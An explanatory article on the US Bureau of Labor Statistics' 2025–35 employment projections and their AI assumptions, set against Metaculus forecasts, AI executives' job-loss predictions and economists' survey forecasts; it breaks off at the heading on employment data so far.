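# AI forecasters' criticisms of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections

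## How the BLS projects employment and what it assumes about AI

Each year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects how many jobs the country will have in ten years, in total and in each of about 800 occupations. The BLS assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. Some AI forecasters, including contributors to the prediction website Metaculus, expect employment to shrink. They object that the BLS's assumption leaves out the outcomes that matter most if AI advances quickly.

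The BLS is the statistical agency of the Department of Labor that reports the monthly unemployment rate. Most people encounter its employment projections as career advice. Students, parents, jobseekers and school counsellors read them in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, an online guide whose profiles cover about four in five US jobs. State workforce agencies base state and local projections on the national ones, and policymakers use both to decide which training to fund, according to the BLS's *Employment Projections* (news release and technical note, August 27, 2026). Oregon, for instance, applies the national adjustments for AI to its own occupations, according to QualityInfo's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

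The BLS calls these figures projections, not forecasts. In its *Handbook of Methods*, it describes a forecast as an attempt to predict what will happen, and a projection as a plausible scenario that follows from a list of assumptions. These assumptions include no major new wars, no pandemics, no change in the main existing laws, an economy near full employment, and technological change in line with past experience. Much of the dispute is about whether the assumption about technology is still sensible.

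### From the labour force to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Methods Overview* lays out six steps, each of which supplies the numbers for the next.

Analysts start with the Census Bureau's population projections and split the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They multiply the size of each group by the share they expect to have a job or be looking for one, then add up the results to project the labour force.

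The BLS enters that figure, along with assumptions about energy prices and fiscal and monetary policy, into a model of the whole US economy that it licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. The model is designed to reach full employment in the target year, and it projects gross domestic product (GDP) and total employment.

The third step divides projected GDP by product and by type of buyer (consumers, businesses, governments and foreigners). These final sales don't separately show the goods that industries buy from each other, such as the steel in a car. In the fourth step, the BLS uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to convert final sales into the output of each industry. The fifth step estimates how many hours of work that output takes, based on the past relationship between an industry's hours, output, wages relative to prices, and time.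 The BLS then converts the hours into jobs.

Only the last step deals with occupations. Every industry has a staffing pattern, meaning its mix of occupations, such as the number of nurses, cleaners and billing clerks per hundred hospital jobs. The BLS starts with the current pattern, taken from its surveys. Its economists then review research, news, expert interviews and past data, and raise or lower an occupation's share where they expect a lasting change. Analysts may repeat the whole sequence several times until the results of the different steps are consistent.

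The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that new technology can enter the projections at two points. It can raise output per worker, so that an industry needs fewer people for a given output, or it can change the industry's staffing pattern. Neither determines the total number of jobs.

### Full employment and the pace of technology

The projected total depends on the full-employment assumption, which is that nearly everyone in the labour force has work in the target year and most of the rest are between jobs. The BLS assumes this because nobody knows whether 2035 will be a boom year or a slump, and a guess would be of little use to a student choosing a course in 2026. The assumption removes the business cycle from the projections and leaves the slow changes in what kinds of jobs exist.

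It also ties the number of jobs to the number of workers. In the technical note the BLS states that a projected increase in labour supply results in an increase in employment, and that it therefore projects no overall shortage or surplus of labour. (The match is loose, because some people hold two jobs.)

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the labour force in the target year is 100 million, 4% of it is between jobs, and the other 96 million people have one job each, 60 million in services and 36 million in manufacturing. A worker today produces $100,000 a year.

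- If output per worker grows 1.5% a year, it reaches about $116,000 after ten years, and the economy produces about $11.1 trillion.
- If AI doubles that growth to 3% a year in both industries, output per worker reaches about $134,000, and the economy produces about $12.9 trillion.

Projected employment is 96 million at both the slower and the faster rate of productivity growth. At the faster rate, each industry's workers produce about 16% more, and customers buy the extra output, so each industry needs the same number of workers.

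The BLS says in its technical note that if faster productivity growth is uniform across industries, output is higher and "employment is the same". If productivity doubled only in services, the method could move jobs between services and manufacturing, but the total would stay at 96 million as long as full employment held. The BLS has no data on which to base differences in productivity growth between industries and does not include them. Under this method, AI can redistribute jobs but cannot reduce their number unless the BLS also projects that fewer people will look for work or drops its full-employment assumption. A projection of rising total employment therefore does not show that the agency has considered mass job loss and found it unlikely.

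In its 2024–34 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) projected that output per hour in private business outside farming would rise 1.7% a year, the same rate as over the previous decade, and that unemployment would be 4.1% in 2034, compared with 4.0% in 2024.

In its August 2026 technical note, the BLS acknowledges that AI has raised the prospect of faster technological progress than in the past. It says that if technology advances much more rapidly than it has historically, past relationships in the data are unlikely to hold and its projection methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The BLS also writes in its *Handbook of Methods* that the methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". The critics and the agency therefore agree that the methods are unsuited to such change, but differ on how likely it is and whether a statistical agency should publish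 numbers for it.

### The projections for 2025–35

The BLS projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. This is an increase of 5.9 million, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The slowdown is mostly due to demographics rather than AI. In its overview of the previous edition, which projected total growth of 3.1%, the BLS attributed the slow growth to an ageing population and a labour force that expands more slowly. This is to be expected, because the BLS method derives the number of jobs from the number of workers.

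The BLS projects that healthcare support jobs will grow 13.3%, the most of any major occupational group. It expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow 7.3%, about twice the average, and office and administrative support jobs to shrink by 4.0%, a loss of 752,100 jobs, the biggest of any group.

The BLS expects AI to raise employment in some fields and lower it in others. It projects that employment of data scientists will grow by 34.6%, partly because of demand for AI systems, and that utilities, a small sector, will grow fastest because data centres need electricity. It attributes part of the projected decline in office work to automation, some of which uses AI, and part of a projected 1.4% decline in sales jobs to AI sales tools.

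### How the BLS adjusts for AI

The BLS does consider AI in its projections, contrary to the complaint that it ignores the technology. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by BLS staff, describes how. The staff used published scores of AI exposure (how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do) to choose which occupations to study. They researched whether AI would save labour, replace it or create demand for it in each occupation, and then altered the staffing patterns. For the 2025–35 edition they considered language models, image and video generators, and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Most of the resulting changes fall in computer, arts and media, business, sales, office and legal work, according to the BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

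The adjustments are small because the BLS makes them "conservatively", only where it sees convincing evidence of a long-term change. In the early 2000s, for example, it saw digital cameras displacing film and projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, before the historical data showed any decline (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025, *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*). Employment actually fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s the BLS made no adjustment to its truck driver projections for self-driving vehicles, because it judged that regulation and safety concerns would slow their adoption. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

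The same article examines several occupations that AI might affect, using information available in June 2024. The BLS does expect job losses among insurance claims adjusters. Insurers already use drones to photograph damaged property, and AI can draft the payout estimates that adjusters used to prepare. Machovec and colleagues report a projected decline of 4.4% from 2023 to 2033, from 345,200 jobs to 330,000. A year later, the projected decline was 5.1%. In its table of reasons for the newer figure, the BLS wrote that software and AI "will automate much of this work". The projected decline is modest for an occupation with that much automation, which implies that demand, slow adoption or both will prevent larger losses.

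By contrast, the BLS projected that employment of software developers would grow by 17.9%. Machovec and colleagues grant that AI suits the occupation's tasks well, but they argue that cheaper programming may lower the price of software, that people may then buy more of it, and that someone has to build and maintain the AI systems. They allow that productivity could still grow faster than demand, but they saw "no clear evidence" for it. The weak point of this argument is the burden of proof. Whether demand for software will grow faster than output per developer is an open empirical question, and where the evidence is thin the BLS relies on the historical pattern, which for developers meant growth. In the 2024–34 table of reasons, both entries for software developers are reasons for growth.

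Since then, the agency has lowered its projection for the occupation twice. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a profile in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, gives the figures for 2025–35.

| Edition | Software developers, first and last year | Software developers, growth | Computer occupations, growth | All occupations, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
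| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 to 1,995,700 | 17.9% | 11.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 to 1,961,400 | 15.8% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 to 1,892,600 | 10.2% | 6% | 3.5% |

The latest growth figure for developers is 10.2% based on the job counts, which the profile rounds to 10%. The projected employment levels are more informative than the growth rates. The BLS now projects about 103,000 fewer developers for 2035 than it projected two editions ago for 2033. Projected growth for computer occupations as a whole has fallen by nearly half.

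The published figures cannot show how much of these revisions is due to AI, since the BLS warns that its projections combine all factors and do not isolate any one technology. The number of developers rose by only 1.5% between 2023 and 2025, and a method that extends past trends would produce a lower projection for that reason alone, whatever had caused the slow hiring. The revisions do show that annual updates can change an occupation's outlook substantially in two years, and that a student who enrolled because of the 17.9% projection was relying on a figure that would soon change. The current profile still labels the growth "much faster than average", and its outlook text mentions AI only as a source of demand.

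### The AI exposure categories

In August 2026 the BLS added a separate product that classifies every occupation's AI exposure as low, moderate, high or very high. The BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the agency combined five outside sources.

Three of the sources are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had human experts and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half, and Eisfeldt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo much the same question. The other two are based on records of AI use. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic matched conversations and software requests to the company's model Claude with occupational tasks, and Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft did something similar with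 that company's assistant, Copilot.

The BLS ranked the occupations within each source and estimated some missing values. It then calculated each occupation's median rank across the theoretical sources and its median rank across the two records of use. A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of median ranks into the four categories. It placed firefighters and dental hygienists in the low category and customer service representatives and personal financial advisors in the very high category.

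The age of the inputs is a serious weakness. The theoretical sources are based on AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier, before agents that can work through long tasks, and most of the five leave out image and video generation. The usage data are from 2024 and 2025 but may overrepresent early adopters. Another limit is that the categories rank occupations against one another and do not measure how much AI can do. As with the productivity example, if AI became better at every occupation's tasks without changing the ranking, every occupation would stay in the same category.

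The BLS states that AI exposure is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption or worker replacement, and that it does not distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps a person do it. The BLS projects job losses in some highly exposed occupations and growth in others. TechInformed, a technology news site, counted 206 occupations in the top exposure category and highlighted two of them. By 2035, the BLS projects that employment will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

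## Forecasters who expect employment to fall

The most detailed criticism of the BLS projections comes from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which went online in April 2026 with job forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Few AI researchers have addressed the projections directly. For instance, in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek urged a US Senate forum to prepare for AI that could automate most work within 5 to 20 years, but he did not mention the BLS.

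### The objections

The critics mainly object that planners rely too much on the past. At the Hub's launch, Metaculus wrote that workforce policy, education planning and career guidance "still rely heavily on backward-looking data", while AI can change far faster. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan (2026) asked whether existing tools for understanding the economy can keep pace. In *Enhancing BLS Methodologies for Projecting AI's Impact on Employment*, Satyadhar Joshi (2026) calls for the BLS to go beyond extrapolation. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market*, Ethan Heppner (2025) found that past BLS projections often got the direction of change right but understated its size.

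Korinek argues that AI could reduce employment even if the economy keeps creating new jobs, as sceptics point out it always has when machines took over old ones. Korinek's reason is that every new job is a new combination of abilities people already have, so machines that acquired all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. The argument fails if employers still need some ability that AI lacks, because displaced workers can then move into jobs that use it, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

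A more serious objection is that the BLS method cannot show a net loss of jobs caused by AI, because it assumes full employment. Metaculus does not make this point, but it follows from the BLS technical note explaining that assumption. Anyone who compares the BLS total with a forecast of job losses is therefore comparing an assumption with a forecast.

The BLS also publishes a single figure for each occupation, with no range, whereas Metaculus asks its forecasters for a full probability distribution. In its 2026 news release, the BLS acknowledges that the precision of its figures "does not account for the inherent uncertainty" of long-term change, and it advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes. That advice is little help in this dispute, because the forecasters disagree with the BLS about the direction. The same criticism applies to Metaculus to a lesser extent,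 since the Hub's main page shows only medians and the ranges are on a separate dashboard.

Schools and governments use the figures for planning anyway, and some readers treat them as evidence about AI. Josh Bersin's *US Workforce In 2035* (2026), a commentary for human-resources managers, contrasts the talk of AI job losses with the new projections and concludes that "we now know the opposite is true". Bersin also expects labour shortages. Neither conclusion follows, because the BLS assumes full employment and says it projects no overall shortage. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) is more careful, but it also contrasts the projections with "all the talk of an AI job apocalypse". The BLS is partly responsible for such readings, because the summary that journalists see first announces 5.9 million new jobs, while the full-employment assumption is left to the technical note.

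### How Metaculus makes its forecasts

Metaculus launched the Hub with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The Hub covers total employment, 15 occupations or groups of occupations, wages, working hours, productivity and the prospects of new graduates.

Anyone can register and forecast on Metaculus, which combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Five of the participants are "Pro Forecasters", who have to publish their reasoning. Metaculus selects them for their high scores on at least 75 questions with known outcomes. Forecasters don't stake money, but they compete for prizes and places on accuracy leaderboards.

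The forecasters choose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of economists, AI researchers or any other group. Only 61 people had forecast total employment in 2035 by December 5, 2026. Metaculus cites its record, in which events its forecasters gave a 70% chance have happened about 70% of the time. It also acknowledges that the Hub's questions are longer-term than its usual ones, so this record is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

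Metaculus will resolve the occupation questions using the BLS's own Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an annual survey of employers. The BLS advises caution in using this survey to measure trends, partly because occupational categories change. Metaculus plans to convert any new categories back to those of 2025.

### What the forecasters expect

The median forecast on the Metaculus dashboard, as updated on December 5, 2026, is that US employment will be 2.2% lower in 2035 than in 2025. The 25th and 75th percentiles are −11.3% and +4.5%. The median forecasts for earlier years are no change by 2027 and a fall of 0.9% by 2030, so the forecasters expect more of the decline after 2030 than before.

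The Hub's text also gives a median of −4% for 2035. This appears to be one forecaster's estimate, since it is above a first-person comment and does not match the dashboard.

Most of the forecasts are milder than they were at launch. The table compares the figures Metaculus announced in April with those on the June and December dashboards.

| Median forecast for 2035 | April 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
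|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, change from 2025 | about −3% | −2.0% | −2.2% |
| Average of the three occupations with the lowest forecasts | −17.2% | −8.3% | −9.6% |
| Average of the three occupations with the highest forecasts | +4.6% | +8.7% | +6.9% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Average working week, hours | 34 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| Trade-school and community-college awards, change from 2024–25 | +26% | +6.0% | +9.6% |

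The June and December averages for occupations are simple averages of three medians, the method Metaculus describes on the Hub. The employment forecasts softened only until early June, while the forecasts for graduate unemployment and working hours continued to soften after that. Since June, the forecast for total employment has barely changed, although the number of people forecasting it for 2035 rose from 37 to 61. Some of the changes may therefore reflect new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

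Forecasts for software developer employment became more pessimistic between June and December. The median forecast for 2035 fell from −8.1% to −10.4%, but the optimistic end changed more. In June the forecasters saw a one-in-four chance that the number of developers would grow by more than 25%, and by December they gave the same odds to growth of more than 4.9%. The BLS projects growth of 10.2%, which is now well above the forecasters' middle half of −31.8% to +4.9%. The BLS counted about 1.72 million developers in 2025 and projects 1.89 million in 2035, while the forecasters' median implies 1.54 million. The full-employment assumption cannot explain this gap by itself, because it fixes the total number of jobs and not the number in any one occupation.

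The forecasters also expect employment to fall by 9.7% for financial specialists and 8.8% for people who sell services. They expect the number of registered nurses to grow by 11.8%, engineers by 4.9% and physicians by 4.0%.

The forecasters and the BLS are closer on productivity than the argument about AI might suggest. The forecasters' median estimate is that US labour productivity will rise 27.5% from 2025 to 2035, or about 2.5% a year. The BLS's 2024–34 edition projects 1.7% a year, which would add up to about 18% over ten years. That is just inside the middle half of the forecasters' estimates, which runs from 17.5% to 40.2%.

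The forecasters and the BLS differ more over what happens to workers whom employers no longer need. The forecasters' median for the *long-term* unemployment rate in 2035 is 3.9%, with a middle half of 2.2% to 7.0%. In its 2024–34 edition, the BLS assumed that total unemployment would be 4.1% in 2034. If the forecasters are right, the long-term unemployed alone will make up nearly as large a share of the labour force as the BLS assumed for all the unemployed. The forecasters therefore disagree with the BLS about full employment at least as much as about the pace of technology.

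### Why they expect it

Ľuboš Saloky, one of the Pro Forecasters, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, close to the bottom of the middle half of the group's forecasts. Metaculus quotes Saloky's view that AI is "capital intensive, high-skill biased, and labor saving", so that the owners of capital gain at workers' expense. Saloky thinks AI will take over work faster than employers find new uses for people. The 11% includes discouraged workers, who have given up looking for a job. Official unemployment figures exclude them, so employment could fall substantially without a matching rise in the unemployment rate.

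Another forecaster whom Metaculus quotes thinks that until 2030, many jobs will survive because some essential part of them still needs a person, even if AI can do the rest. Economists call this the O-ring effect. The forecaster also expects cheaper services to attract more customers, which is the argument BLS staff make about software developers. But the forecaster thinks AI will have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh both effects, unless a political backlash or a technical obstacle slows it down.

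Patrick Molgaard, also a Pro Forecaster, expects AI to change the economy faster than almost any earlier technology but thinks job losses could still lag well behind what AI can do. New companies built around AI need several years to displace established ones, and many jobs include a long list of minor tasks that AI will be slow to master. Molgaard also doubts that AI caused most of the layoffs that companies have blamed on it.

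Molgaard gives the example of photographic process workers, whose number took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, after digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete. The BLS uses the same occupation to show that it can anticipate technological change. The example supports Molgaard's point about delay, but a 50% fall in five years is far steeper than anything in the Hub's median forecasts and would be a severe shock in an occupation as large as software development.

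The forecasts also differ from the AI exposure scores that researchers, and now the BLS, use to rank occupations. Teachers score high on exposure, but the median forecast is that their employment will fall by only 3.3% by 2035, because forecasters expect parents and schools to want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to displace some of them. The median forecast for labourers and movers is a 6.5% fall.

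### How much of the gap is due to AI

At the launch, Metaculus described a "six-point gap, driven by expectations about AI" between its forecasters and the government. It compared its forecast of about −3% for 2025–35 with a BLS projection of 3.1% growth for 2024–34. Both sources now cover the same decade. The forecasters' median is −2.2% and the BLS projection is +3.5%, a gap of about 5.7 percentage points. On the BLS's count of 170.3 million jobs in 2025, the forecasters' median implies a loss of 3.8 million jobs, while the BLS projects a gain of 5.9 million.

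The BLS figure nevertheless lies within the middle half of the forecasters' probability distribution. They see a better than one-in-four chance that employment will grow by more than the BLS projects. They also see a one-in-four chance that it will fall by more than 11.3%, or about 19 million jobs, an outcome the BLS projections don't include. For someone planning a retraining programme, the risk of a very large loss probably matters more than the gap between the BLS's and the forecasters' central figures.

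The two sources may not count the same thing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Definitions*, the projections count jobs, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. The agency's household survey counts people, and its payroll survey counts only payroll jobs outside farming. The Metaculus question is about "US employment levels", which could mean people or jobs. The difference probably matters little here, because both sources give percentage changes. It would distort the comparison only if second jobs, farm work or self-employment became much more or less common by 2035. The mismatch could be larger for individual occupations, because the employer survey used to resolve those questions leaves out the self-employed, while the projections include many of them.

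To find out how much of the expected decline is due to AI, Metaculus also asks for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event happens. For one question, forecasters assume that AI stagnates on benchmarks and stays at roughly its 2026 level. Their median forecast for 2035 is then growth of 0.7% instead of a decline, with a middle half of −5.2% to +6.0%. The median is still 2.8 points below the BLS projection, so about half of the gap remains.

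This split is only approximate. Different groups answered the two questions, as 48 people forecast the stagnation case for 2035 and 61 forecast the general one. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters expect changes of −9%, −2% and +3%, and under stagnation they expect +1%, −1% and +4% respectively. The median rises by three points, from −2% to +1%, although two of the three forecasts rise by only one point.

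The general forecast already includes some chance that AI will stagnate. If the forecasters put that chance at 20% (an invented figure) and medians behaved like averages, their forecast for continued progress would be about −3.0%. The difference between the progress and stagnation forecasts would then be 3.7 points instead of 2.9.

Existing AI could still spread even if AI progress stagnated. On the Metaculus page for this question, forecasters note that today's models will become much cheaper to run and that companies will learn to get more out of them. AI may therefore account for part of the remaining 2.8 points. Forecasters also list causes that have little to do with automation, including low immigration, an ageing population and a crash in the value of technology companies. A crash is more likely if AI disappoints investors, so the stagnation question does not isolate the effect of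 the technology. The BLS deliberately excludes booms and slumps from its projections, so any allowance forecasters make for a crash widens the gap.

For a second conditional question, forecasters assume that real GDP grows. Their median forecast for 2035 is −1.2%, one percentage point higher than the general forecast. Fear of a recession could therefore explain some of the expected decline, but most forecasters still think that employment is more likely to fall than rise even if the economy grows.

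### Mistakes about the BLS

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prepares its employment projections annually, not "every two years" as Metaculus states in its launch announcement. Metaculus still has a point about speed, since its forecasters can respond to a new AI model within hours, while the BLS may take a year.

The other mistake, which affects the argument, is that Metaculus lists the BLS figures under projections "not accounting for AI" and treats them as a baseline with no AI or limited AI. The projections do account for AI in some occupations, although the BLS's adjustments are cautious enough to make "limited" defensible.

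Metaculus uses this baseline to argue that AI is the main reason for its forecasters' pessimism. It reasons that ageing is unlikely to explain a decline, since the BLS already allows for an ageing population and still projects growth. That is a reasonable argument about ageing, but the BLS total is not an estimate of employment without AI. Because the BLS assumes full employment, its total could be the same with a great deal of automation or none. The stagnation forecasts are better evidence, and they suggest that AI progress explains why the forecasters expect a decline at all, but only about half of the gap between their forecasts and the BLS projection.

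## Predictions of large white-collar job losses, and the data so far

Some heads of AI companies predict larger and faster job losses than the Metaculus forecasters, whose median forecast is a 2.2% fall in employment by 2035. Their statements below don't mention the BLS projections. Some predict what tasks AI will be able to do, while others predict job cuts or the share of people who will be out of work. AI could take over many tasks without causing many job losses, and even large job losses wouldn't keep unemployment high if the people affected found other work.

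### What the heads of AI companies predict

The best-known prediction is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That period ends in May 2030, and Amodei gave no probability for either outcome.

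Amodei has since changed emphasis several times. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May 2026, he was more hopeful, suggesting that people whose jobs AI mostly automates could do far more of the part that remains, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", but gave no figure or date.

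In the latest version, from November 25, 2026, Amodei warned that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers in the next five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). "Growing numbers" is a weaker claim than "half". If the five years start from the new warning, the deadline has also moved from 2030 to 2031.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter timeline in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. He said AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. His prediction is about tasks and doesn't include an estimate of how many lawyers or accountants will lose their jobs. A Fortune headline, listed beside Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*,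 described it more broadly as 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI".

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while society became far richer (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported that by June 2026 Altman and Amodei were both talking less about unemployment and more about productivity and new opportunities (*Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026).

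### Why AI might differ from earlier automation

Amodei's first reason, which Korinek also gives, is that AI that did most cognitive tasks better than people would leave displaced workers few jobs to move into. His second is that AI may improve too fast for economies to adapt as they usually do, through falling prices, growing demand and retraining. Because AI is software, a company can also switch to a better model without building or installing new machinery.

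The main counterargument is the Jevons paradox, which Amodei himself cited in May 2026. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. For a similar effect to preserve jobs, demand must grow as much as output per worker. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker can spend the whole day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much, so employment in that occupation holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, employers need 30% of the workers they had. If AI does only half of the job, output per worker doubles, and demand has to double as well.

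The argument for stable employment therefore weakens as AI takes over more of each job, and it fails if AI takes over the whole job. It also depends on demand growing quickly enough. Amodei acknowledged in the same conversation that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

Another objection is that these people have a product to sell. Employers who believe AI can replace staff have a reason to buy it, and investors who believe this have a reason to value its makers highly. Amodei replies that the warnings are meant to give governments and companies time to prepare, and rejects the view that AI merely needs "better marketing". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme, and is willing to help fund its proposed responses to unemployment.

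Commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which way the predictions are biased, because alarm can both advertise the product and invite regulation. When Amodei sounded more hopeful in May, Lichtenberg suggested that he had either really changed his mind or found alarm politically damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, linked the industry's softer tone to preparations for selling shares to the public. The predictions have to be judged on other evidence, some of which comes from Anthropic's own economists.

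Anthropic comes closest to criticising official statistics when it writes that government statistical agencies "were built for slower-moving economies". It wants the agencies to have more money to track job losses as they happen, but it doesn't discuss ten-year projections.

### What 10–20% unemployment would mean

According to Karger and colleagues, about 270 million civilians aged 16 and over live outside institutions in the US, and 62% of them (about 167 million people) are in the labour force. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

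| Unemployment rate | Unemployed people | Increase over November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (November 2026) | 6.7 million | none |
| 10% (Amodei, low end) | 16.7 million | 10 million |
| 20% (Amodei, high end) | 33.5 million | 27 million |

The BLS assumed unemployment of 4.1% for 2034, or about 6.9 million people in a labour force of today's size. Its full-employment assumption excludes the other 10 to 27 million. The table may also understate the loss of work because it leaves out discouraged workers.

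Anthropic's economists have published scenarios that put Amodei's range in context. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, users can choose assumptions about AI and see what they imply for jobs and growth up to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three cases:

- In the "modest" scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks, GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment barely changes.
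- In the "substantial" scenario, AI does 12% of tasks, GDP is 8.3% larger, unemployment is 4.6%, and white-collar employment falls by about 4%.
- In the "extreme" scenario, AI does nearly a third of the work, GDP is 32% larger, unemployment is nearly 12%, and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%.

Even the extreme scenario, in which unemployment rises from 4% to nearly 12%, is near the bottom of Amodei's range. In that scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). That leaves more than 7% of workers without a job, which roughly accounts for the rise in unemployment. The scenario isn't a worst case, because the model leaves out recessions, advances in robotics, and the chance that laid-off workers spend less and so cause further layoffs.

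### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed a wider range of people, most of whom have no stake in an AI company. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected responses from 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of highly accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a pace of AI progress, then for scenarios in which progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid.

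In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. The scenario requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as these workers, but doesn't require employers to have adopted it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

The table shows the median forecasts. In each cell, the first figure is the general forecast and the second assumes rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over the five years leading up to the date. Participation is the share of adults in the labour force, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

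| Group | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

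The "AI experts" are the company staff and the policy researchers together. Karger and colleagues mostly don't report the two separately, so the table can't show how company staff alone differ from economists. The AI experts' forecasts for 2030 are close to the economists'. The two groups differ more about 2050 if progress is rapid. In that case the AI experts expect faster growth, but also higher unemployment (8% against the economists' 6%) and a smaller share of income going to workers (40% against 45%). Neither group's median unemployment forecast reaches 10%, the low end of Amodei's range.

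These forecasters expect most of the effect to come from people leaving the labour force, not from higher unemployment. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is for participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. With slow AI progress, it falls to 59.2%, mostly because of ageing. The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. The low end of Amodei's prediction implies a similar number of extra unemployed people, but about 20 years earlier.

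The participation forecasts matter for the BLS projections because a smaller labour force would lower projected employment even under the full-employment assumption. Each percentage point of participation represents about 2.7 million people.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions for the rapid scenario, the combined forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050.

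Karger and colleagues tested whether economists expect modest effects because they underestimate AI. They separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how a given amount of progress would affect the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects accounted for 39.7% of the total variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, while disagreement about the speed of progress accounted for 0.2%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. Better AI models alone may therefore not bring the economists to agreement. The split isn't exact, because two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI systems of quite different ability.

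The survey has other weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to get their sample, and they warn that the historical charts in the survey may have anchored respondents to past trends. A separate panel, polled in February 2026, rated rapid progress as more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

### The employment data so far

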